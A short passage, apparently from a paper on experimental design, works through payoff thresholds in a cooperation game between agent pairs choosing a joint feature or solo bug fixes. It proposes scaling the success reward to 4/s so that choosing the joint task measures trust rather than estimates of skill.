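At a 51% success rate, attempting the feature together is worth slightly more to each agent than the 2 points it would get if both fixed bugs. But an agent that expects its partner to attempt the feature can get 3 points by fixing a bug, so even an agent that fully trusts its partner does better by choosing the feature only if the success rate is above 75%. An agent that declines joint work at lower rates may be judging the pair's ability correctly, and a test that doesn't account for this would count the refusal as distrust.

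The experimenters should therefore first assign pairs to the joint task, without giving them a choice, to measure the success rate, s. They can then set the reward for success at 4/s, which restores an average of 4. If s is 51%, for example, the reward would be about 7.8, and the threshold would again be two thirds for an agent that cares only about its average payoff. Each agent would also need to know the success rate, because one that overestimated it might choose the feature out of confidence in the pair's skill rather than trust in its partner.
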